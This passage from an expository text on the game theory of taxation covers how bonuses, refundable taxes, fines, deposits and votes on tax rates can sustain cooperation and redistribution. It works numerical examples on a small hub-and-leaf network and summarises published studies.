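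If the government spends its whole budget on bonuses, cooperation rises inside the range and falls outside it. The upper limit is therefore a stable level, and the lower limit in the last column is a tipping point below which cooperation collapses. Lower accuracy raises the tipping point and reduces the highest level of cooperation the government can sustain.

Identification also costs money. Vaccario and colleagues assume a cost per agent proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, where the government is guessing, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. In their main example, the cost as printed would be 3.5 per agent at 90 percent accuracy, but at most about 0.4 would be left after bonuses and mitigation. The curves they plot therefore appear to assume cheaper identification, so the next table uses 0.1 × ln(p/(1 − p)). It otherwise keeps the settings of the previous table,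 with the mitigation cost of 2.

| Accuracy | Identification cost per agent | Highest level of cooperation the government can fund |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 | 69% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 81% |
| 98% | 0.39 | 84% |
| 99% | 0.46 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | 72% |
| 99.99% | 0.92 | none |

Beyond about 98 percent accuracy, the government spends more on catching the remaining errors than it saves on bonuses. These agents therefore cannot reach perfect cooperation either, even though they make no mistakes themselves. At a 40 percent tax, the government could afford perfect cooperation only with perfect accuracy, which would be infinitely expensive.

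### Adjusting accuracy over time

A government that doesn't know the right accuracy at the start has to adjust it as cooperation changes. Vaccario and colleagues first compare three policies with a mitigation cost of 3.781 per defector, without including identification costs in the budget.

The "naive" policy identifies cooperators less accurately as cooperation grows, setting p = 1 − f/2. Cooperation then either disappears or settles at about 35 percent, depending on its starting level. The "adaptive" policy raises accuracy when cooperation is below a target and lowers it when cooperation is above. With a target of 60 percent, cooperation keeps cycling between about 40 and 80 percent. The "pressing" policy sets the target at 100 percent, so accuracy only rises. It produces high and stable cooperation from a much wider range of starting points than the naive policy.

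The cycle arises when the target is too low. More cooperation lowers the accuracy a government needs by cutting mitigation costs, which frees money for bonuses, but it also raises the required accuracy by increasing the minimum bonus. The first effect is larger at low levels of cooperation. A small rise in cooperation then funds larger bonuses, which raise cooperation further, while a small fall does the reverse. The adaptive policy responds too late to hold cooperation at its target. A target is stable only above the level of cooperation at which the required accuracy is lowest, about 48 percent in the example with a mitigation cost of 2.

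When the government pays for identification from its budget, aiming for the highest cooperation it can fund can make cooperation collapse. If cooperation falls slightly short of that target, the adaptive policy raises the accuracy of identification above the optimum. The extra checks leave less money for bonuses, so cooperation falls further and the policy adds still more checks. Most of the simulated paths that began near the optimum ended with no cooperation.

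Vaccario and colleagues recommend moving the accuracy of identifying cooperators towards its optimal value and keeping it there, regardless of how cooperation changes. This works if enough agents cooperate at the start and the initial accuracy is not too low. The government must also know the optimal value, which depends on how agents respond to incentives and what identification costs.

### Other ways to fund and direct bonuses

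A government can cap its spending by dividing a fixed sum among all cooperators, as in *The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007). A lone cooperator receives the whole sum, so the reward is largest when cooperation is rare. *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2007) applies the same rule to networks in simulations that start with very few cooperators. The cap on spending also limits cooperation, because each cooperator's share shrinks as others join. With four interactions and agents who choose the better-paid move, a sum of 2 per member keeps 37 percent of the population cooperating, and full cooperation requires 8 per member.

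Another option is a rule under which taxes and subsidies always balance, whatever people contribute. *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods* reports an experimental test of such a rule, proposed by Falkinger in 1996, which taxes people who contribute less than the average and subsidises those who contribute more. The rule induces higher contributions. In the example with 70 percent cooperation and perfect identification, it would charge each defector 4.76 and pay each cooperator 2.04, leaving everyone with 10.44. At full cooperation nobody would pay anything, and a 40 percent tax on all income would be unnecessary.

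This saving also depends on accuracy. At 70 percent accuracy, the government would have to fine each suspected defector 9.86. A cooperator earns 8.4 from its games on average, so the 30 percent of cooperators fined by mistake would typically end the round with a negative balance. Withholding a bonus by mistake would only leave a cooperator with less than it expected.

Where players retaliate, the bonus may only need to cover the risk of the first round. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation* (Kangas, 2023) models pairs in which each player either uses Tit for Tat or always defects. With payoffs of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and four rounds on average, a player does better with Tit for Tat if at least a third of possible partners also use it. A penalty that removes the whole temptation payoff lowers this share to 14 percent. A general reward of 2 per encounter for Tit for Tat players lowers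 it to zero, because it offsets their first-round loss against a defector. Kangas does not discuss who pays for the reward, but it is only a twelfth of the 24 that two cooperators each earn from an encounter.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on which cooperators receive it. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulate players on a grid with four neighbours each. Some players defect, some only cooperate, and others cooperate and also give up income either to punish defectors or to reward cooperators. Subsidising plain cooperators had little effect, while subsidising those who punished or rewarded their neighbours substantially improved both cooperation and total income net of the subsidies. Without support, the income these players give up tends to leave them earning less than plain cooperators, and others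 stop copying them. The subsidies came from outside the population, so the simulations do not test whether a tax could fund them.

### Refunds that depend on everyone's income

A very small tax can be enough to sustain cooperation if the government returns the money under ideal conditions. Zhang (2024), in *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, gives an example in which two players earn 100 each by cooperating, while one who cheats earns 102 and leaves the other with nothing. Without a tax, they earn an average of 2 in the best equilibrium. The government taxes all income at the same rate and uses both incomes to decide who gets the money back. If both players earn 100, it refunds their tax. If one earns 102 and the other nothing, it gives all the tax to the victim. Otherwise, it gives nothing back.

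Average income first jumps at a tax rate of 1/103, from 2 to 51. At that rate, a player who is being exploited prefers receiving the victim's payment to retaliating, so exploitation becomes an equilibrium. Nothing improves again until the rate reaches 1/51, about 2 percent. Cheating is then no longer profitable, because 102(1 − t) ≤ 100, and average income jumps to 100. Zhang warns against setting the rate just below a jump, where a slightly higher rate would bring a large gain.

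The 2 percent rate depends heavily on the payoffs. The general condition is t ≥ (T − R)/T, which gives 40 percent for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Schweitzer and colleagues also need a 40 percent tax to fund full cooperation, since their condition, tR ≥ (1 − t)(T − R), rearranges to the same formula. With Zhang's payoffs, their bonus would need only a 2 percent tax too.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players' combined pre-tax earnings jump at tax rates of 1/6 and 2/5. Below about 17 percent, both defect and earn 2 in total. Between 17 and 40 percent, one exploits the other and they earn 5. Above 40 percent, both cooperate and earn 6. At 39 percent, the exploiter keeps 3.05, just above the 3 it would get by cooperating, so a slightly higher tax is enough to make it cooperate.

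Zhang judges each tax by the best equilibrium it allows, reasoning that a trusted government can announce that equilibrium and expect people to follow it. A small tax cannot always remove bad equilibria. In the earlier game, where the players get less if both choose B than if both choose A, both choosing B would remain an equilibrium under a 5 percent tax, because a player who switched to A alone would still get nothing.

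Zhang also points out that if a fixed fund replaces the tax, a trustworthy authority needs enough cash for every payment it promises, including those it never expects to make. The guarantee in the small network has the same weakness in a general collapse.

Zhang proves that, with refunds of this kind, a government that sees only incomes can reach as good an equilibrium as one that sees what people did. In the population with four random partners, a cooperator earns 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 and a defector 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20. If nobody reports a false income, only an income of 12 leaves doubt about whether someone cooperated.

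## Keeping players from evading, refusing or leaving

Zhang's small refundable tax works only if players report their incomes honestly, and most of the schemes described so far also assume that an outside authority can take the money. Without such an authority, a designer has to work out what each player would lose by evading the tax, refusing to join or cutting their links.

### What the hub would accept

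In the earlier pool of five, every player pays a share t of its income and gets back an equal rebate. If everyone cooperates, the rebate is 24t/5 = 4.8t. Each leaf then has 3 − 3t + 4.8t = 3 + 1.8t, so the leaves gain at any positive tax rate. The hub has 12 − 12t + 4.8t = 12 − 7.2t, and its participation constraint depends on what it would earn outside the scheme.

If all the leaves would defect after the hub refused the tax, the hub accepts any rate, because refusing would leave it with 4 and even a 100 percent tax leaves it with 4.8. If all the leaves would go on cooperating, it accepts no tax. If one leaf would stop cooperating, refusing would leave the hub with 10, so it accepts a rate of up to 2/7.2, or 28 percent. The limit rises to 56 percent if two leaves would stop cooperating and 83 percent if three would.

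The leaves may not want to carry out the threat, because a leaf loses 2 a round if it stops cooperating and gains at most 1.8 a round from the hub's membership.

The hub can also leave the scheme one link at a time. If the hub and a leaf hide their link, each saves 3t in tax. Revenue falls by 6t, which lowers everyone's rebate by 1.2t. The hub and the leaf therefore each gain 1.8t, or 0.9 at a 50 percent tax rate, while the other three players each lose 1.2t.

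### Transfers that leave nobody worse off

A regulator who can enforce transfers can have more options than these figures suggest. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each adjust a continuous choice, such as a price or an output. The transfers must add up to zero, and every player must end up with at least what it earned before. With three or more players, the regulator can choose the best outcome by its own measure of welfare, provided total income does not fall. With two players, at least one must also be making the choice that maximises their total income, given what the other does.

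The transfers give each player its old income plus a share of the increase in total income. The theorem does not cover the small network, because players there choose between two actions, but the same accounting applies. Moving from universal defection to cooperation raises total income from 8 to 24. Sharing the extra 16 equally would give the hub 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 and each leaf 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, the same as a proportional tax of two thirds with equal rebates. If everyone was already cooperating, there is no increase to share, and any transfer makes someone worse off.

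Sometimes the best-connected player needs compensation. Yan and colleagues model 86 firms linked by joint research, in which each firm's output lowers its partners' costs. They prove that, when this effect is weak, maximising total income reduces a firm's own profit if the square of its number of links exceeds twice its partners' combined number of links. The hub would be such a firm, since it has four links and each leaf has one, and 16 exceeds 8. The hub's extra output would help the leaves more than the hub, so they would have to pay it.

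Favouring some players too strongly can eliminate the whole gain. In a pricing example with four firms, the regulator gave their profits very unequal weights, and every firm earned exactly what it had before.

### Paying tax as a second cooperation problem

A player may want the scheme to exist but prefer that others pay for it. Di Mauro, Pluchino and Biondo (2018), in *A Game of Tax Evasion*, simulate a community in which each taxpayer gives 2 units a turn to randomly chosen others. Evaders give nothing but face a 40 percent chance of a fine of 3, or 1.2 on average. If a share f of the community pays, everyone receives 2f on average. Compared with a community where nobody pays, an evader is better off by 2f a turn and a taxpayer by 2f − 0.8. Evaders therefore always do better than taxpayers, although everyone is better off by 1.2 if all pay than if nobody does. If fewer than about 40 percent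 pay, the taxpayers would be better off if nobody did. With the same fine, paying would cost less than evading on average only if the chance of being fined exceeded two thirds.

Repetition can deter evasion, just as it deters cheating. Suppose the leaves respond to evasion by defecting permanently. The hub's best deviation is to cheat all four leaves and pay no tax in the same round. It then earns 20, with no rebate because the leaves have no income to tax, and 4 a round afterwards. It stays honest if

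12 − 7.2t ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5 + 0.45t.

At a 50 percent tax rate, the hub's critical discount factor is 0.73 if it can evade the tax and 0.39 if it cannot. The same tax therefore helps cooperation when it is compulsory but harms it when players can avoid paying. A hub with a discount factor of 0.75 would pay a rate of up to 56 percent. A leaf's critical discount factor stays at 1/2 at any rate, provided a leaf that evades the tax also loses its rebate.

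### Self-enforcing tax constitutions

Perroni and Scharf (2003), in *Viable Tax Constitutions*, argue that all taxation has this character, because governments have no enforcement power beyond that of their supporters. They also reject the threat of permanent breakdown. Once the hub has evaded, the five players earn 8 in total instead of 24, and they would all gain by cooperating again.

An alternative is to fine a player that fails to pay its tax. The player must hand over its whole income for one round, while the others pay less, so that total spending on public goods stays the same. The others withhold part of their own contributions until the player pays the fine. They have no reason to waive the fine because they gain from it.

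Let y be a player's income, c its normal tax, and a the benefit it gets from each unit it pays. Postponing the fine by one round saves the player (1 − a)y now. It costs the player y − c in the next round, when it pays the fine instead of the normal tax. The tax is therefore sustainable if

(1 − a)y ≤ δ(y − c), or c ≤ y[1 − (1 − a)/δ].

With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, the highest sustainable tax is a third of income. It can never be all of income, because the fine would then be no worse than the tax.

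The highest sustainable tax also rises more than proportionally with income. Richer players owe larger fines, and withholding a larger sum does more damage per unit to the public good, so the value of a is higher for them. If a is 0.5 for people who earn 3 and 0.6 for people who earn 12, the highest sustainable taxes are 1 and 5.6, or 33 and 47 percent of income. The tax is progressive even if no one wants more equal incomes.

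In a very large population, a player's payment hardly affects what that player receives, so a is close to zero and voluntary fines cannot sustain any tax. To sustain one, the group must be able to seize income. If it can seize half of an evader's income, the highest sustainable tax at δ = 0.75 is again a third of income.

If income can be seized, however, individuals may also try to seize it from one another, and the poorest have the least to lose. Perroni and Scharf show that property may then be secure only if the poor receive transfers that stop if they seize anything. Even these transfers may not be enough. Suppose half the population has nothing and each of them could seize 40 percent of a rich person's income. At δ = 0.75, each would need a transfer of 0.4/0.75, or 53 percent of that income, to refrain. If the group can seize half of a rich person's income as punishment, the rich would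 pay at most 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percent, which is less than the poor would need.

### Tax riots

Honest reporting can also collapse because people expect others to lie. In *Tax Riots*, Bassetto and Phelan (2004) study a government that taxes people who report high incomes, gives money to those who report low ones, and can audit only a fixed share of the population. The government chooses the best scheme under which people report honestly if everyone else does. Bassetto and Phelan prove that, under certain conditions and in a large enough population, this scheme also has an equilibrium in which everyone reports a low income.

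Suppose 50 people earn 12 each and 50 earn 3 each. Those who report 12 pay 4 each, and those who report 3 share the revenue equally. The government audits 30 of those who report 3 and takes everything from anyone it catches lying. An honest high earner keeps 8.

| People who report a low income | Chance of an audit | Payment to each | Average income of a high earner who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (one liar) | 59% | 3.8 | 6.5 |
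| 75 (half the high earners lie) | 40% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 100 (all the high earners lie) | 30% | 0 | 8.4 |

In the model of Bassetto and Phelan, once more than half of the high earners lie about their income, high earners are better off lying than being honest, even though the government has nothing left to hand out. Redistribution strengthens the incentive to lie, because the best scheme shares income more equally when many people report being poor, which raises the tax on anyone who still reports a high income.

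They propose three remedies.

1. The government can make honesty the best choice whatever others do, at the price of less redistribution. In the example, a tax just below 3.6 instead of 4 is enough.
2. It can let people who report low incomes take a bet that pays off only if many others are lying. If anyone takes the bet, the payments to the rest stop depending on what they report, so lying gains them nothing.
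3. If it knows how many people are poor, it can cancel all taxes and payments whenever noticeably more people than that claim to be. Nobody then has a reason to join a riot.

### Paying for a record of reputations

Players may willingly tax themselves if the money funds something that makes cooperation possible. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models a large population in which players help those with a good reputation. Helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b. If everyone judges reputations privately, opinions diverge until cooperation collapses and everyone earns nothing. An institution that publishes a single verdict on each player can prevent this.

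The most players would pay in tax is the income the institution adds, which is (b − c) times the rate of cooperation. With b = 3, c = 1 and an institution of one member who misjudges 10 percent of cases, the maximum is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The institution also audits players and gives tax evaders a bad reputation, so others stop helping them. Players who cooperate but evade the tax cannot spread if the probability of an audit exceeds the tax divided by this maximum. A tax of 0.9, half the maximum, therefore needs an audit probability above one half.

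A low tax makes the institution's members cheap to bribe because it keeps their salaries low. A member who would lose the job if caught accepts a bribe equal to the salary times the chance of detection. With 100 players, the same payoffs and an evader who always defects and bribes its way to a good reputation, checking the member in 2.3 percent of rounds is enough to make bribery unprofitable if the tax is half the maximum, compared with 3.7 percent if it is a quarter.

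Groups that already cooperate internally would pay less for a central institution, since it adds less to their income. Kessinger and Plotkin conclude that institutions in such groups are more open to corruption. The small network has a similar problem. Suppose δ = 0.6 and the hub's temptation payoff on one link is 7. A public record would make cooperation possible on that link, which would be worth 2 a round to the hub and 2 to that leaf. It would be worth nothing to the other leaves, who already cooperate. The hub could not be charged the full 2, because it could cheat everyone, refuse the fee and average 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 4 = 11.2 a round. It therefore stays honest only if the fee is at most 0.8.

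### Refundable deposits

A deposit can replace a permanent power to tax. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, study games with a known last round, in which cooperation normally unravels from the end. After each round, players can deposit money with a neutral intermediary, who returns it when the game ends but keeps the deposits of the first player to deviate. Depositing is voluntary, but a player who does not deposit counts as having deviated.

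The smallest total deposit that works is T − R, the gain from defecting in the last round. In the small network this is 2 for a leaf and 8 for the hub, however patient they are and however long the game lasts. For example, in a three-round game with δ = 0.75, each leaf deposits 1 after the first round and 1 after the second.

| Decision in | Value of cooperating from then on | Value of cheating |
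|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.5625 × 5 = 6.31 | 5 + 0.75 + 0.5625 = 6.31 |
| Round 2 | 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.75 | 5 + 0.75 = 5.75 |
| Round 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |

Three rounds are just enough, because the leaf never gains by cheating. The hub would deposit 4 after each of the first two rounds. If it also owed a tax at rate t that it could evade, with the equal rebates described above, its deposits would have to total 8 + 7.2t, or 11.6 at a 50 percent rate.

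Since deposits earn no interest, the cheapest plan is to collect them as late as possible. Earlier deposits cost more but leave a margin for mistakes. A larger total can cover a fee for the intermediary, and it can also allow a milder punishment, in which some players keep cooperating after a deviation.

These deposits can sustain cooperation when players know when the game will end, but they do not help when players are impatient. Salizzoni and colleagues find that deposits fail wherever permanent punishment would fail in an endless game, so players with a discount factor of 0.4 would still defect. A 50 percent tax on each link's income above 3 would keep those players cooperating, if someone could enforce it. Deposits also don't transfer money between players, so they neither reduce inequality nor fund a guarantee. The intermediary must see what everyone does and pay refunds as promised.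 It cannot run out of money, because it never owes a player more than that player paid in.

### How each failure would show in the data

Revenue falls whether players evade, refuse or leave, so to tell which has happened, a designer also needs to compare reports across links and audit some of them. The table assumes a 25 percent proportional tax on the small network.

| What happens | Total reported income | Visible links | Revenue | What a check finds |
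|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates and pays | 24 | 4 | 6 | Reports match |
| Hub refuses to pay | 24 | 4 | 3 | Reports match, but one bill is unpaid |
| Hub reports 4 instead of 12 | 16 | 4 | 4 | Hub reports 1 on links where leaves report 3 |
| Hub and one leaf cut or hide their link | 18 | 3 | 4.5 | Reports match; an audit may find the link still in use |
| Tax riot: everyone reports 1 per link | 8 | 4 | 2 | Reports match, but audits find higher incomes |
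| Cooperation collapses | 8 | 4 | 2 | Reports match and audits confirm them |

One player's lie is easy to detect because no outcome of the game gives one partner 1 and the other 3. A riot is harder to detect because when both partners report 1, their reports are consistent. Without audits, a riot looks exactly like a collapse of cooperation, and a floor of 2 would pay out 4 a round in either case. The designer should respond to a riot by auditing more or lowering the tax on high reports. But in a real collapse, incomes are low because players have stopped cooperating, so more audits would not raise them.

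## Choosing the level: welfare criteria and voting

Schemes that sustain cooperation among the same players can leave them with very different incomes. In the pool of five, for example, a tax at rate t leaves the hub with 12 − 7.2t and each leaf with 3 + 1.8t when everyone cooperates. If the players' discount factor is at least 1/2 and they cannot avoid the tax, cooperation is an equilibrium at every rate from 0 to 100 percent, so stability gives no reason to prefer one rate to another.

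### Three criteria

The utilitarian criterion picks the scheme with the highest total welfare. The maximin criterion picks the scheme under which the worst-off player does best. The Nash criterion, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the players' gains over what they would have without an agreement and picks the scheme with the highest product. In the table, "without an agreement" means that everyone defects, which gives the hub 4 and each leaf 1.

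| Tax rate | Hub | Each leaf | Total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 24 | 128 |
| 25% | 10.2 | 3.45 | 24 | 223 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 3.9 | 24 | 311 |
| 67% | 7.2 | 4.2 | 24 | 336 |
| 100% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 24 | 167 |

If welfare is measured by income, the utilitarian criterion ranks all tax rates equally, because the tax only moves money between players and the sum is always 24. If an extra unit is worth less to a player who already has more, each unit moved from the hub to a leaf raises the sum until incomes are equal. Full equalisation, at 4.8 each, is best under maximin with either measure of welfare.

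The Nash criterion gives a tax rate of two thirds if the players would stop cooperating without the scheme. At that rate the five players share the gain from cooperation equally, which maximizes the product of their individual gains because the sum is fixed. If they would go on cooperating without the scheme, the hub can only lose from a tax, and the criterion gives a rate of zero. A designer who uses the criterion therefore first has to establish what would happen if the players failed to agree.

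The choice is easier when players are impatient. With a discount factor of 0.4, the pool of five sustains cooperation only at rates of about 48 percent or more. Below that everyone defects and the total is 8, so a utilitarian now chooses a rate above the threshold, much as the government in the income-mobility model sets its tax to make voluntary giving sustainable. The hub also prefers a 48 percent rate to no tax, since it gets 8.6 instead of 4.

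Criteria can also conflict when an incentive scheme raises total welfare. *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy* (Gemici, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2018) studies road tolls. In its simplest network, drivers choose between a road that always takes 1 unit of time and a road whose travel time equals the share of drivers on it. Everyone takes the second road, which then also takes 1, although an even split would cut the average travel time to 0.75. Tolls can bring about that split. But when all drivers make the same trip, tolls always raise the Gini coefficient, because they cost the poor a larger share of their income. The model does not return the toll revenue to drivers, and an equal rebate might reverse the result.

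### Letting the players vote

Each leaf's income rises with the pool's rate t, and the hub's falls. If the five players vote on the rate, the four leaves vote for 100 percent and the hub votes for zero, so the leaves win by four to one. The result depends on who may vote and how much weight each vote has. If each player had one vote per link, the hub's four votes would tie with the leaves' four.

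The majority's choice is also the maximin choice here, but only because the worst-off players are the majority. Suppose instead that four players are all linked to one another and a fifth is linked to just one of them. When everyone cooperates, they earn 12, 9, 9, 9 and 3, an average of 8.4. The three players with 9 would lose from any tax with equal rebates, so they and the richest player vote it down, and the poorest gets 3 instead of the 8.4 that full redistribution would give.

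Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, turn this into a general theory. Under majority rule with universal suffrage, the voter with the median income decides the tax rate. A few very high incomes usually pull the mean above the median, so this voter gains from a proportional tax with equal rebates. With fixed incomes, however, nothing would stop the median voter from equalising everything, and Meltzer and Richard object that such a theory explains too much. In their model, people work less as the tax rises, and voters know it. The deciding voter's preferred rate satisfies

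ȳ + t × dȳ/dt − y = 0,

where ȳ is mean income before tax, dȳ/dt is its response to the rate, and y is the voter's own income before tax. A slightly higher rate costs the voter y and returns ȳ through the rebate, less the revenue that disappears because people earn less.

We can apply this to the small network if we leave defection aside and assume that earning an income of y takes effort worth y²/(2w), with w = 12 for the hub and 3 for a leaf. Each player then chooses to earn w(1 − t), so without a tax the hub earns 12 and a leaf earns 3. For a leaf the condition becomes 4.8(1 − t) − 4.8t − 3(1 − t) = 0, so t = 1.8/6.6, or 27 percent. A player who could earn nothing would choose 50 percent, the rate that raises the most revenue. The hub would choose zero, like anyone whose earning capacity is above average.

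The criteria now select different levels even though no one defects. Welfare in the table is a player's income after tax and rebate, minus the player's effort, and the Nash product uses zero as the disagreement point.

| Rule for choosing | Tax rate | Hub's welfare | Each leaf's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0 | 6.00 | 1.50 |
| Nash product | 18% | 4.74 | 1.72 |
| Maximin or majority vote | 27% | 4.13 | 1.75 |

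Meltzer and Richard predict that taxes rise when mean income rises relative to the deciding voter's, and when poorer people gain the vote. In the example, the leaves would prefer a tax rate of 14 percent instead of 27 if mean earning capacity were 1.2 times theirs instead of 1.6. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, reports that data from US states contradict the prediction that more inequality brings more redistribution.

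### When one rate wins every vote

Majority preferences over taxes can form a cycle, as in the earlier example with three voters. A vote gives a stable result only if some option, called a Condorcet winner, beats every other in a two-way contest.

In *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, Gans and Smart (1996) identify a simple condition that guarantees a majority winner when voters choose along a single dimension. For a tax rate, the condition is that whenever a voter prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone poorer does too. The median voter's favourite rate then beats any higher rate, because the median voter and everyone richer prefer it and together form a majority. It also beats any lower rate, because the median voter and everyone poorer form a majority for it.

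The condition allows preferences with more than one peak. With a discount factor of 0.4, the hub's income falls, jumps and falls again as the tax rate rises. The hub prefers a 48 percent tax to no tax, and no tax to a 20 percent tax, which would cost it money without making anyone cooperate. The third voter in the cycle has the same ranking, but no cycle arises here because the leaves always prefer the higher of two rates, so full equalisation still wins.

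### Voting on a rate and a floor together

Stability is harder to obtain when voters choose a tax rate and a guarantee at the same time. Suppose three voters have incomes of 1, 3 and 8, and collecting a tax at rate t wastes a share t of the revenue. The rest can fund the guarantee, equal payments to all, or both.

| Scheme | Poor voter | Middle voter | Rich voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
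| 12.5% tax, equal payments | 1.31 | 3.06 | 7.44 |
| 5% tax, floor of 1.52 | 1.52 | 2.85 | 7.60 |

The poor and middle voters prefer equal payments to no tax. The poor and rich voters prefer the floor to equal payments, because it gives the poor voter more and costs the rich voter less. The middle and rich voters prefer no tax to the floor. Every other combination also loses to some alternative. A scheme with a floor loses to one with no tax, or to one with a slightly lower floor and tax, because the middle and rich voters gain from the change. Among the schemes without a floor, the 12.5 percent tax beats all the others but loses to the floor of 1.52.

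Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore influence the outcome. If forward-looking voters fix the rate first and the floor second, they end up with the 12.5 percent tax and no floor, although a majority prefers the third scheme. The cycle disappears if collecting the tax wastes nothing, because poor and middle voters then both do best under full equalisation.

*Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) shows that when policy has two dimensions, there is generally no Condorcet winner, even if voters differ in only one respect. There are exceptions. *Voting over flat taxes in an endowment economy* (1996) proves that a majority equilibrium exists when people with fixed incomes vote on a tax rate and a tax-free allowance together.

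A designer can avoid the problem by letting voters choose only one number, such as the rate of a proportional tax with equal rebates. But this limits the available policies. *Politics and Income Taxes* (Berliant and Boyer, 2022) points out that some non-linear schedule can usually make someone better off than a linear tax does without making anyone worse off.

### What voters can see

Meltzer and Richard assume that voters are fully informed, but people on a network mostly see their neighbours. Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic (2025), in *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization*, tested how this limited view affects votes on a tax. They divided 1,440 US participants into 60 groups of 24. In each group, nine people started with a score of about 200 and fifteen with about 20. Everyone voted on a proportional tax rate, the median vote won, and the group shared the revenue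 equally. A 100 percent tax would have given everyone 87.5, so a poor participant who cared only about money should have voted for it.

Participants knew the range of scores in the group, but saw only eight other people's scores. Ten groups played under each of six arrangements. The last two columns give the average of the eight scores each participant saw.

| Arrangement | Rich people among the eight a rich voter sees | Among the eight a poor voter sees | Average in a rich voter's view | Average in a poor voter's view |
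|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 3 | 3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Segregated | 8 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Mostly similar people | 6 | 2 | 155 | 65 |
| Mostly different people | 2 | 6 | 65 | 155 |
| Rich visible | 6 | 6 | 155 | 155 |
| Poor visible | 2 | 2 | 65 | 65 |

Tsvetkova and colleagues based their predictions on a model in which voters estimate the likely rebate from the scores they see. Voters also dislike having less than the people they can see and, to a smaller degree, having more. In the segregated arrangement, poor voters see no one rich enough to tax and rich voters see no one who needs help, so both should favour low taxes.

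The segregated groups did choose significantly lower taxes than the others in all three rounds. Their votes were also less polarised (less spread out) than in the groups where poor voters saw mostly rich people. In those groups, many poor participants voted for a 100 percent tax. When the rich were visible to everyone, rich voters did not raise their votes, and polarisation increased. The model had predicted agreement on high taxes in this case, because rich voters would also overestimate the rebate. In later rounds, after participants had seen the results of the tax, the poor voted for higher rates and the rich did not change their votes.

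The segregated poor ended up poorest but were satisfied. The poor who saw mostly rich people ended up relatively well off, but they were the least satisfied with their scores and thought the outcome least fair. A maximin planner would therefore keep rich and poor apart if judging by satisfaction, but mix them if judging by income.

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. Most votes were close to the 20 to 25 percent that most US residents pay in tax, probably because the instructions described the choice as a tax. With ten groups per arrangement and fifteen comparisons, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. The small network is an extreme version of the arrangement in which people mostly see others unlike themselves, since each leaf sees only the hub and the hub sees only leaves. If the pattern carries over to this network,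 the leaves will vote for a high tax and still resent the hub.

### Whether a vote changes behaviour

Voting may affect cooperation as well as the choice of scheme. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had 276 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new partner drawn from the group each round. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, two defectors earned 40 each, and a lone defector earned 60 while the partner earned 10. After ten rounds, the groups voted on a fine that would cut a lone defector's earnings from 60 to 48. With the fine, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, and cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates with a probability above about 94 percent.

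For each group, a computer decided at random whether to count the votes or impose its own choice, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare people who had voted the same way and now faced the same fine. In the next round, 82 percent of those who had voted for the fine cooperated when the vote had decided the matter, compared with 58 percent when the computer had. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 percent. A tax that relies on players expecting one another to cooperate may therefore work better if they chose it, although the experiment tested a fine and did not redistribute money. Nearly half of the students voted against the fine, so a group may reject a rule that would make cooperation possible.

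### Behind the veil of ignorance

All these voters knew whether they were rich or poor. Behind the veil of ignorance that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), they would not. Suppose the five players choose the rate of the pool before they know who will be the hub. A player with a one in five chance of that position expects

(12 − 7.2t)/5 + 4(3 + 1.8t)/5 = 4.8

at any rate, so a risk-neutral player is indifferent. A player with logarithmic utility values the untaxed gamble at only 3.96 and prefers a certain 4.8.

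Pinheiro and Santos's argument from average income holds in the small network when the players' discount factor is 0.4. A 48 percent tax then raises the average from 1.6 to 4.8, so even a risk-neutral player would choose it. If the players would cooperate without the tax, the average does not change, and the only reason to adopt the tax is a dislike of risk or inequality.

Experiments support part of the argument. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite studies in which people who were unsure of their own position preferred more redistribution, treating it as insurance.

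Rawls thought that the choice behind the veil was too important, and the odds too uncertain, for anyone to gamble, so people would judge each set of rules by its worst position, a criterion known as maximin. The economist John Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of every position and concluded that people would maximise average utility. In the example with effort, Rawls's reasoning leads to a tax of 27 percent, and Harsanyi's leads to none if the players are risk-neutral. Maximin looks extreme in this case, because raising the rate from 18 to 27 percent increases each leaf's payoff by only 0.03 and lowers the hub's by 0.62. Maximising the average payoff looks just as doubtful to a leaf, which would receive no transfer from the hub however large the gap between them.

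Robert Nozick objected to the whole approach because he held that the justice of a distribution depends on how people acquired what they have. The hub earns its 12 on four links that the leaves joined willingly, and both partners on each link earn the same. A defender of Rawls can answer that a player's place in the network is largely luck. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract binds nobody. A hub that never agreed to the tax does not owe it just because it would have agreed, and if the hub is free to leave, the hypothetical contract gives it no reason to stay.

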